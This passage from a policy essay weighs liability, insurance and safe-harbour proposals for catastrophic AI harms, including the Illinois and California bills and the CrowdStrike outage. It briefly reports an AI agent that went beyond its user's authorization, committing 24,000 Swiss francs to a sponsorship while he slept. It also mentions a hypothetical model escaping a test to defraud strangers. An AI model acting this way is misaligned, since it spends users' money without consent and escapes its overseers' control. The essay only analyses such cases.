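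His proposed mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to certain catastrophes. Each developer would need roughly $2 billion or more of cover. The policy could not exclude biological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or systemic harm from the wide deployment of AI agents. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, as the largest technology companies would otherwise do. A subsidiary shares its parent's interests, so it would be a poor check on overconfident management.

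Trout contrasts this with requiring thousands of companies to carry perhaps $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and use past claims to work out what to charge. That approach works for small accidents, but a catastrophe would do too much damage for insurers to wait for one before setting premiums.

Since ordinary insurers probably would not sell $2 billion of cover, Trout wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to inspect models. It would also have a reason to fund safety research that no single developer wants to fund, because a discovery that made every member's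 models safer would reduce the claims it has to pay.

Trout's precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which nuclear operators own together. According to the NRC, it insures the cost of stabilizing and cleaning up a member's own site, for which the agency has required at least $1.06 billion of cover since Three Mile Island. Insurance that pays the public comes instead from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies that is closer to Trout's second choice. The nuclear mutual is therefore evidence that competitors can insure one another's property, but it has not had to compensate the public for a disaster.

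### Making every developer liable for the rest

Even $2 billion would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that when one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, all the others must cover the rest. He models this on state insurance guaranty funds, which charge surviving insurers to pay the customers of one that has failed.

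Suppose a court awards $50 billion against a developer that can pay only $20 billion. Four other developers would owe the remaining $30 billion in proportion to their riskiness. If their shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would pay $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a company's computing power use, model size and AI revenue. These measure a company's size more than its caution, so a large developer that tested its models thoroughly could owe more than a small, reckless one.

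The main purpose of the plan is to make rivals watch one another. A developer that might owe $12 billion for a competitor's mistake has a reason to ask how that competitor tests its models. It also has a reason to give away software that detects dangerous behavior, even to rivals. Developers might agree to common safety practices and outside audits, and Friedman would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. They could also set up a mutual insurer to cover these bills, as many large American law firms have done for malpractice claims.

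A developer may take more risks if others share the cost, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's simplest safeguard is that the others would pay nothing until the responsible developer had exhausted its own money. But he says bankruptcy could deliver its staff and technology to a less careful competitor, so the others might start paying earlier and treat the money as a loan that the responsible developer has to repay.

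Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt company cannot pay. His plan would move that burden to other developers, who understand the technology and could press a reckless competitor to stop.

The closest test of this idea is the second layer of the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1975 has made every nuclear operator liable for part of the damage from any other operator's accident. Yet Trout notes that operators formed no mutual and no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island, when they began paying premiums in advance, and he concludes that shared liability may not be enough. The evidence is thin, since the accident came only four years after the new rule and may alone have frightened operators into cooperating. Still, managers probably respond less to a payment they may never owe than to a premium due every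 year.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Split evenly, a $10 billion loss would be about $100 million for each of 95 reactors but $2 billion for each of five developers. If a catastrophe destroyed public trust in AI, all five might lose customers and investors just when they had to pay. Friedman acknowledges that the plan also depends on the courts, because the other developers owe nothing unless a court first holds one developer liable.

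### The state as the last insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government program for losses too large for the whole industry to cover. Developers would pay a fee in advance for each training run above a certain level of computing power, and the state would cover the damage if a catastrophe followed. At the risk in Weil's clinical-trial example, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $2 billion.

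No insurer has the records needed to estimate that chance, so Trout proposes that the government regularly survey independent experts and the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards opinions that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts must say whether the chance of a certain disaster exceeds 1% and predict how others will answer. On average they predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" scores the logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41, while each "no" scores the logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13. An expert who believes the chance exceeds 1% tends to treat her own opinion as a sign that others share it. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so her best way to score well is to answer honestly, as long as most others do too.

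Developers would still be tempted to understate the danger to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, keeping developers a small minority of the respondents, and heavily fining any who coordinate their answers. He says the few existing studies of the method fit the theory, but that the method needs more testing. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if nearly all the experts overlooked the same danger, the fee would be too low.

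Some of the money would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add to their contributions. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Four contributions of $1 million would bring a project $16 million, including $12 million from the government, while a single contribution of $4 million would bring no government money. The formula would therefore favor research that helps several developers.

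Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear operators used to pay for federal protection. The government calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so running a plant more carefully did not lower the fee. The fee he proposes would depend on computing power, so it has the same weakness unless the survey also considers each developer's safeguards.

### Do insurers prevent harm or only pay for it?

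Pooling losses compensates victims whether or not it reduces risk. Trout's mutual is also supposed to make developers more careful, by inspecting them, charging more for greater risk, or refusing cover. But pooling creates moral hazard, because a company that has passed on part of its losses has less reason to avoid them.

Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on insurance against cyberattacks, one of the closest existing markets to AI insurance. According to Trout, they found that insurers struggled to judge how well a customer protected itself and set premiums largely by its size and industry, so a company could save little on its premium by improving its security. Some insurers also hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden after an attack, which reduced the customer's liability but increased the risk of further harm.

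Trout accepts that insurers would struggle to price the difference in risk between one developer's technology and another's, but says they can refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do with customers that let employees log in with only a password. Even a crude premium based on scale would make a rapid, wide release more expensive, which matters if competition is pushing developers to release too much too soon. He adds that a government agency would find the risks just as hard to judge, because developers have most of the expertise.

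He reviewed other industries and found mixed results. Insurers have coached employers more on avoiding discrimination suits than on avoiding discrimination, and insurers of company directors have often failed to curb misconduct. Insurance for frequent, small pollution spills did little for safety or made companies less careful, while insurance for rare disasters such as large oil spills seems to have made them more careful.

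Trout's strongest example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect the plants, and charges more when they find problems. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the NRC. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A well-known government-commissioned estimate had put it at once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This shows that insurers can estimate a rare danger well, but it is weaker evidence that they reduced the danger, because the NRC was regulating the same plants.

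Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not considered. In the 2020 pandemic, life insurers, who had long planned for epidemics, coped fairly well, but business-interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns. Trout points out that governments and markets did not foresee the lockdowns either. He proposes that insurers search systematically for new threats, since merely recognizing a danger helps them price it. Such searches would help with engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids, which experts already discuss, but less with a kind of failure among interacting AI agents that nobody has imagined.

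Negligence cases often depend on common practice, so a single insurer that covered every developer could keep its costs down by letting that practice stay lax. Under strict liability, it could save money only by preventing accidents or disputing their cause. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, but he argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that insurers cannot fully replace regulators.

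### Who should bear the largest losses?

Weil objects that the nuclear model leaves the worst part of the risk with the public. If a company's liability stops at $16 billion, a $500 billion catastrophe costs it no more than a $16 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make AI safe at every level of capability. In his view, the Price-Anderson model makes sense only if liability exists mainly to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes.

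Trout replies that the public already bears this risk, because after a disaster no government could credibly refuse to help the victims or to rescue an industry that the economy depends on. The Fukushima disaster supports his argument, since the Japanese state ended up paying even though the plant's operator had unlimited liability. He argues that if the state will end up paying anyway, it should charge developers beforehand.

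The reply holds only if the charge reflects the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Trout and colleagues similarly call the federal terrorism insurance program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They add that the Price-Anderson Act has earned the government a modest profit, but this is weak evidence that the price was right, since no accident has yet come close to the limit.

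Friedman's plan partly avoids Weil's objection because it moves the excess to other developers before the public has to pay. It still fails once the whole industry runs out of money, and none of these plans could compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. Trout concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay for one. For that risk, he describes his fee as a tax meant to make developers weigh the danger before they train a model.

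Weil's punitive damages have the same purpose, but a court could award them only after a smaller accident. Trout shares the doubts about juries' estimates and adds that developers might spend money on better lawyers instead of safer models. Under his plan, a developer would pay for the risk even if its models never had an accident.

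## The view that developers' liability should be limited

Weil, Friedman and Trout want AI developers to pay more for catastrophic risk, or to pay earlier. Other scholars, and at times some developers, want the law to limit what developers owe. A cap sets the maximum a developer can owe. A safe harbour protects a company from certain suits if it meets stated conditions, such as passing a safety audit. A milder version, the rebuttable presumption, requires a court to assume that a company was careful until the plaintiff produces evidence otherwise.

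### The cost of charging for every harm

Inventors keep only a small part of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the benefits of new technology since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, a developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused but received only a small share of the benefit would abandon some models that society would be better off having. The security tool in Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability is one example.

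Negligence law can still cause this problem if juries wrongly blame careful developers, who should owe nothing. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 million from a tool that would be worth $200 million to other people. Even after every reasonable precaution, the tool has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm, an expected loss of $50 million. Society would have an expected gain of $160 million from its release. But if juries wrongly blamed a careful developer in one case out of four, the developer would expect to pay $12.5 million in damages and would not release the tool.

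In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that this kind of error is likely. If lawmakers rely on lawsuits, judges and juries without particular expertise will write the first real safety standards for AI, and the facts of whichever cases reach trial will determine what those standards cover. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that ran partly on a model from Anthropic. Someone injured by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little it had done wrong.

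Weil answers that juries already decide technical questions with the help of experts, but this argument is weaker for frontier AI because engineers still disagree about which precautions work.

Ball is mainly concerned with liability for misuse by customers. A person who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. Ball thinks AI will support other activities in a similar way, and that making its suppliers pay for all misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilization. He imagines a world of apes in which one finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and sells the water to the others. If the seller were liable for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, the business would soon close. Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test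 and defrauds strangers.

One weakness of the comparison with utilities is that a power company cannot tell which customer is planning a crime, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that courts have recently been willing to hear suits against other manufacturers for failing to install reasonable safeguards against misuse.

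They also predict that states will disagree about such cases, as they have about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. A developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so the strictest state could in effect set the rule for the country. This is a good argument for a single federal rule, but that rule could be as demanding as any state's. The states' safety statutes also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements for frontier developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. But each state still has its own tort rules.

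### Does liability reduce innovation?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that among American manufacturers with low or moderate liability costs, higher costs were associated with more research spending, probably because companies redesigned their products to make them safer. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high costs, the effect was negative.

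Medical implants show what can happen when liability risk is very high. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, began to break down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on its defense, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

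An earlier paper by the same economists, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), suggests that liability can instead encourage innovation. After states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents mistakes, so limiting their liability reduces demand for it.

These studies do not settle the question for AI, because they count patents and research budgets, which are weak evidence of whether society gained. DuPont could also give up implants at almost no cost, because it earned very little from them, whereas a frontier developer that withdrew its models would have no business left. A company that publishes an open-weight model for free is a closer parallel, because it earns nothing directly from each user. Ball expects that any liability rule would in practice be close to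 strict for such a company, because a plaintiff could always say that keeping the model closed would have been safer. Some of these companies might well stop publishing their models.

### Ball's exchange of protection for audits

A liability limit that protected careless developers as much as careful ones would also encourage the release of tools that do more harm than good. Ball therefore wants developers to earn their protection.

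First, Congress or a state legislature would create a commission. A federal commission would include the heads of agencies with expertise in AI, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. It would license private organisations to act as regulators, after checking their technical and legal competence and their independence from the industry. The commission would have no broad power to write rules.

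Each private regulator then publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose one of these regulators or stay outside the system and face ordinary lawsuits. If the developer joins, its regulator certifies that it meets the standards and audits it once a year. Ball wants several regulators to compete so that they look for cheaper and better ways to check models, perhaps using AI.

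In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm from other people's misuse of its models. If criminals used a certified model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminals but usually not the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also leave in place civil rights law, consumer protection law and liability for harm from the developer's own use of its models.

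Finally, the regulator can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can revoke the license of a negligent regulator. Revocation would strip protection from every developer the regulator had certified, so a company that chose a lax regulator could lose its protection after another company's poorly checked model caused a major harm. Ball hopes this will make companies avoid such regulators.

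Protecting developers from lawsuits if they use a licensed private regulator might not work when there are so few of them. If three of the five leading companies used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to do that. Regulators would also compete for a handful of very rich customers, any of which could take its business elsewhere.

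Ball accepts that lawmakers could weaken the protection. For example, it could apply only to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage, or fewer than a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, a certified developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed

By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February as SB 3444, proposed to protect developers only against suits over the largest harms. It covered any person or organisation that had trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations or had a computing cost above $100 million.

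The bill defined a "critical harm" as one that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A faulty drug-dosing model in a thousand hospitals would probably fall outside this definition, unless a person who made the same mistake would have been criminally negligent.

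The developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it met three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report on the model at the time of release, with a summary of its test results.

The protocol had to describe how the developer tested for foreseeable critical harms, what level of danger would make it act, how it reduced risks and how it protected the model from theft. But the bill set no minimum level of safety and did not require an outside audit. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, so a developer could apparently qualify by writing that it used none.

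A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify more easily, by agreeing to follow the European Union's codes of practice for AI models or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's similar law would also have been enough, so a company that complied with California's SB 53, which grants no immunity, might have gained immunity in Illinois. A developer did not need to publish anything new for a model if it foresaw no material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

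The threshold would have had the strange effect of making it harder to sue over some larger attacks. If a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people with a biological weapon and nobody else was injured, the families could sue for negligence, but if the weapon killed 100 and the developer had published its documents, they would have to prove recklessness or intent.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April 2026 was a change of approach, as the company had until then mostly opposed bills it considered too restrictive, the trade publication PPC Land reports. Policy experts told WIRED that the bill was more extreme than others OpenAI had supported, according to an excerpt in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*, on an Illinois political news site. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, opposed the bill and said its polling found 90% of people in Illinois against exempting AI companies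 from liability, but a single question from a campaign group is weak evidence of settled opinion. Anthropic also opposed SB 3444 and supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that it did not support the safe harbour. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who submitted the testimony, said the company had backed SB 3444 because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for agreement. Miller later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261.

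On May 22, SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, where it had started. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on the bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

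### How California dropped its safe harbour

California considered a bill, SB 813, that was much closer to Ball's plan. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the private certifiers it would create. The March 2025 version would have given anyone sued over a certified AI model or application a complete defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This was broader than Ball's plan, which excludes gross negligence and covers only misuse by others.

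The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems. Under the bill, if one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill because courts can already consider whether a company followed good standards. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed it, objecting, for example, that its criteria were vague and that companies had too small a role in setting standards. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the bill's liability defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers.

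The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, has neither. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can show the jury its audit, but the jury can still find the developer negligent. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

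Only a voluntary system for recognising qualified auditors remains. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on January 1, but the state agency in charge has until January 1, 2028, to set its criteria. Developers can advertise a good audit, and it may help them in court, but it does not give them immunity.

### Vaccines, websites and small aircraft

Supporters of a liability shield for AI developers can point to older American shields. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine had driven most of its American makers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund for people injured by childhood vaccines. A tax on each dose pays for it, and families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Awards for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the program's money reaches victims, compared with roughly 50%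 in ordinary tort suits.

The vaccine program protects manufacturers, but it also has a compensation fund, and the government must approve a vaccine before it can be sold. SB 3444 included neither a fund nor prior approval. Even with the vaccine program's safeguards, its protection of manufacturers is disputed. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that families could not sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept their designs up to date with science.

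Section 230 of a 1996 federal law protects websites and other online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a man who received many threats after an anonymous user posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts with his telephone number. The court ruled against him even though he had told the company about the posts. The rule spared young companies from checking every message, and many people credit it with the growth of social media. This effect is hard to test because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no group for comparison.

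Section 230 gave online services immunity without requiring any safety work, and Congress narrowed that immunity in 2018 after courts dismissed suits by sex-trafficking victims against a classified-advertising site. It is also uncertain whether Section 230 protects AI developers, because it covers liability for other people's words and chatbots generate their own text.

Small aircraft provide better evidence. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that the change reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and filed flight plans more often. When victims can prevent accidents themselves, limiting a manufacturer's liability can reduce accidents. This is relevant to businesses that could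 supervise their AI agents more closely, but not to strangers caught in an epidemic or a blackout, who can do little to prevent it.

### What a shield takes away

A safe harbour can also lead developers to do only as much safety work as the protection requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw a month after its yearly audit. Repairing it would cost $5 million and remove a 1% chance that criminals would use the flaw to do $2 billion of harm. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would make the repair, because its expected damages would be $20 million. A protected developer would owe no damages unless a court found the delay grossly negligent. It might still make the repair to protect its reputation or keep its certificate, but it has less reason to look for the flaw in the first place.

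The California committee's staff called SB 813 a "check-the-box" approach to safety. They said it would set a ceiling where SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a floor. They also expected certifiers competing for customers to lower their standards. Ordinary negligence law sets no such ceiling, because obeying the rules does not by itself protect a company from liability.

The objection is most serious for the largest harms. SB 3444 would have protected a developer from suits over a hundred deaths but not from suits over one injured customer. Large developers could pay many judgments above the bill's $1 billion threshold, so without the bill, the threat of damages could still influence them at that scale. Ball's adjustable version avoids most of this problem by giving full protection below $500 million and less or none above it. But developers might not find it worth joining,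 because they would still face the suits they fear most.

Supporters of a shield can best reply that damages may deter poorly when harms are too large for any company to pay for. If so, the public loses little by giving up the right to sue, and a strict audit in return could be a good trade. SB 3444 did not offer that trade, because developers would have written their own protocols and nobody had to verify them. Ball's plan does offer it, although it depends on regulators that the developers choose. Lawmakers can also require audits without granting a shield, as Illinois has now done.

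## Can diffuse harm be traced to someone and counted as damage?

Proposals to raise or limit a developer's damages assume that an injured person could win a case. She would have to prove that her injury would not have happened without the developer's conduct, that the two were closely enough connected, and that the law compensates her kind of loss. The cyclist hit by the bakery's van could do this with a mechanic's report and a hospital bill. After a worldwide AI failure, many victims could not, partly because the cause might be hard to trace and partly because judges decided long ago not to compensate some kinds of loss.

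### Proving that the model made the difference

An American plaintiff has to prove that, more likely than not, she would have avoided the harm if the defendant had been careful. This standard can defeat every claim when a fault slightly raises a risk that many people already face. Suppose hospitals use a model to recommend treatments, and a fault in it raises the death rate among 100,000 patients from 2% to 2.5%. About 2,000 patients would have died anyway, and the fault causes another 500 deaths. If nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups, the chance that the fault caused any particular death is 500 out of 2,500, or 20%, so every family would lose.

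A federal appeals court reasoned this way in 1995, in a suit by parents who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. Their statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. By that rule, the faulty model would have to kill more than 2,000 of the patients before any family could win on statistics alone. Families have a much better chance if the fault leaves evidence in each case, such as hospital records showing that a model recommended ten times the normal dose, and a doctor can testify to what the dose did.

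Several models may also contribute to the same harm. A criminal might use one model to find a weakness in a bank's software, a second to write the attack code and a third to write emails that fool the staff. If the attack needed all three, each careless developer is a cause of it. Causation is harder to decide if no single model was necessary. When two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally hold both fire-setters responsible. But a developer could argue that if its own model had refused, the criminal would have used a rival's.

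Courts have accepted similar arguments. In *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), unidentified men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex with broken security gates. California's highest court ruled against her because the men might have been tenants, whom working gates would have let in. A developer with weak safeguards could try the same defense if even one other model, perhaps one that anyone can download, would have given the same help.

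Users can also make fault harder to trace. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. The fault could lie in his loose instructions or in the agent's design. As Yao points out, California's law against blaming an AI system's autonomy does not specify how a court should divide responsibility.

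Yao proposes reading the agent's log, which records its instructions and each step it took, to find the point where it went beyond what the user had authorized. Here the user had authorized the agent to approach people but not to buy a sponsorship. Developers would have a duty to build agents that keep such logs and check their limits as they work.

This method suits cases with one user and one agent. In a market crash, thousands of agents might each sensibly sell because prices were falling. Each agent's log would look reasonable, and the harm would come from how the agents reacted to one another, which no single user or developer had chosen.

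### Foreseeable harm and other people's crimes

A developer whose carelessness caused harm may still escape liability if the harm was unforeseeable. Yao argues that AI makes this test hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which falsehood a model will produce and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Other scholars reply that courts should ask only whether misbehavior of that general kind was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this broader test is enough to establish some duty of care, but not to divide the fault among several parties.

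Public warnings make foreseeability easier to prove. If researchers have warned for years that trading agents built on the same model might all sell at once, its developer would struggle to argue that the resulting crash was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply this reasoning to crime. Courts now tend to say that a criminal's act breaks the connection between a company and the harm only if the company could not have foreseen the act, and AI developers have acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. Using such warnings as evidence also gives a cautious company a reason to publish less about the dangers it finds.

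Foreseeability is a flexible idea, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because such suits would be hard to manage. Congress gave gun makers similar protection in a 2005 statute, but it has passed no such statute for AI developers. The US Supreme Court relied on the 2005 statute in 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels.

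### Losses that nobody has to pay for

A plaintiff who can identify the model and prove that the harm was foreseeable may still have no claim if she lost only money. In 1997 part of an office tower's wall collapsed onto Madison Avenue in New York, and the city closed the surrounding streets. A delicatessen that had to shut for weeks sued for its lost income. New York's highest court rejected the claim in 2001 because the collapse had neither injured anyone at the shop nor damaged its property. Most American courts follow this "economic loss rule", with some exceptions. Shops that lost sales because an AI fault stopped card payments for a week would probably get nothing either.

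Judges worry about liability without limit. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, Benjamin Cardozo, then New York's chief judge, warned against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This worry can defeat even a claim for physical injury. When a blackout hit New York City in 1977, a 77-year-old tenant fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. Juries in other cases found that the power company, Consolidated Edison, had been grossly negligent, and his injury was easy to foresee. But his landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court held that the company owed the tenant no duty, because otherwise it might have had to pay too many people.

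One economic argument for refusing claims over lost income is that the claimant can lose more than society does. If a builder causes a delicatessen to close, its customers buy their sandwiches elsewhere, so making the builder pay for every lost sale would punish him too heavily. The argument is much weaker for a systemic failure such as a nationwide card payment outage, because no other shop gains the business.

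Legislatures can change the rule. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets people claim lost profits when a spill damages natural resources they do not own. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill, BP paid billions of dollars to businesses, including many that had lost only income. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI failures, though they would have to decide how far the claims should extend.

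Such a rule would not help after a distorted election, because every voter would have suffered the same wrong and none could show an individual loss. The closest American precedent is Fox News's 2023 agreement to pay $787.5 million to Dominion, a maker of voting machines, over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 presidential election. The settlement compensated Dominion, which had a reputation and customers to lose, but not the voters whom the same broadcasts misled.

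A gradual loss of human influence over the economy would be even harder to sue over. A firm that lawfully replaces its staff with machines commits no tort, and a million firms doing the same would not collectively commit one. A citizen who lost political influence because her government no longer needed her taxes would have no injury that a court recognizes.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 19, 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. No general-purpose AI model caused the failure, but a bad update to a widely used model could spread in much the same way, with one supplier delivering the same fault to all its users at once. The source of the CrowdStrike failure was clear, so the case is a useful test of how much victims can recover when tracing is easy.

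The CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion, according to *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release from Parametrix, which sells insurance against such failures. A quarter of the companies were affected, losing an average of about $43 million each. Healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion, banks $1.1 billion, and the six airlines in the group about $860 million, or $143 million each. The estimate excludes indirect losses, smaller businesses, and the rest of the world, so the total was larger.

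Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had low policy limits or large deductibles. Fortune (2024) reported two other firms' estimates of insured losses, one of $300 million to $1 billion and the other of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Some of those claims are in dispute. In July 2026 an insurer was asking a federal court to declare that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*).

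Delta Air Lines filed the most prominent lawsuit. It canceled about 7,000 flights in five days, compared with United's 1,500 or so, and put its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the companies' 2022 contract capped its liability and excluded indirect losses. Its lawyer expects CrowdStrike to pay single-digit millions of dollars at most, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If he is right, Delta will recover less than 2% of its claimed loss.

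Georgia's economic loss rule makes the cap hard to avoid, because it generally stops a company from using tort law to recover money it lost under a contract. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe refused to make an exception in May 2025. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports her reasoning that Delta and CrowdStrike were both "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to different terms. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

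The judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence because Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have caught the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta may also argue that CrowdStrike trespassed on its computers, because Delta had opted out of automatic updates. CrowdStrike says the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals, as Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports.

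Causation is in dispute too, even though everyone agrees that the update crashed the computers. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta took so long to recover because its systems were outdated and it turned down offers of help. A jury could therefore blame Delta for part of its loss, much as it might blame a hospital that had no way to check doses when its AI model failed. The case and a suit by CrowdStrike against Delta were both still pending in June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

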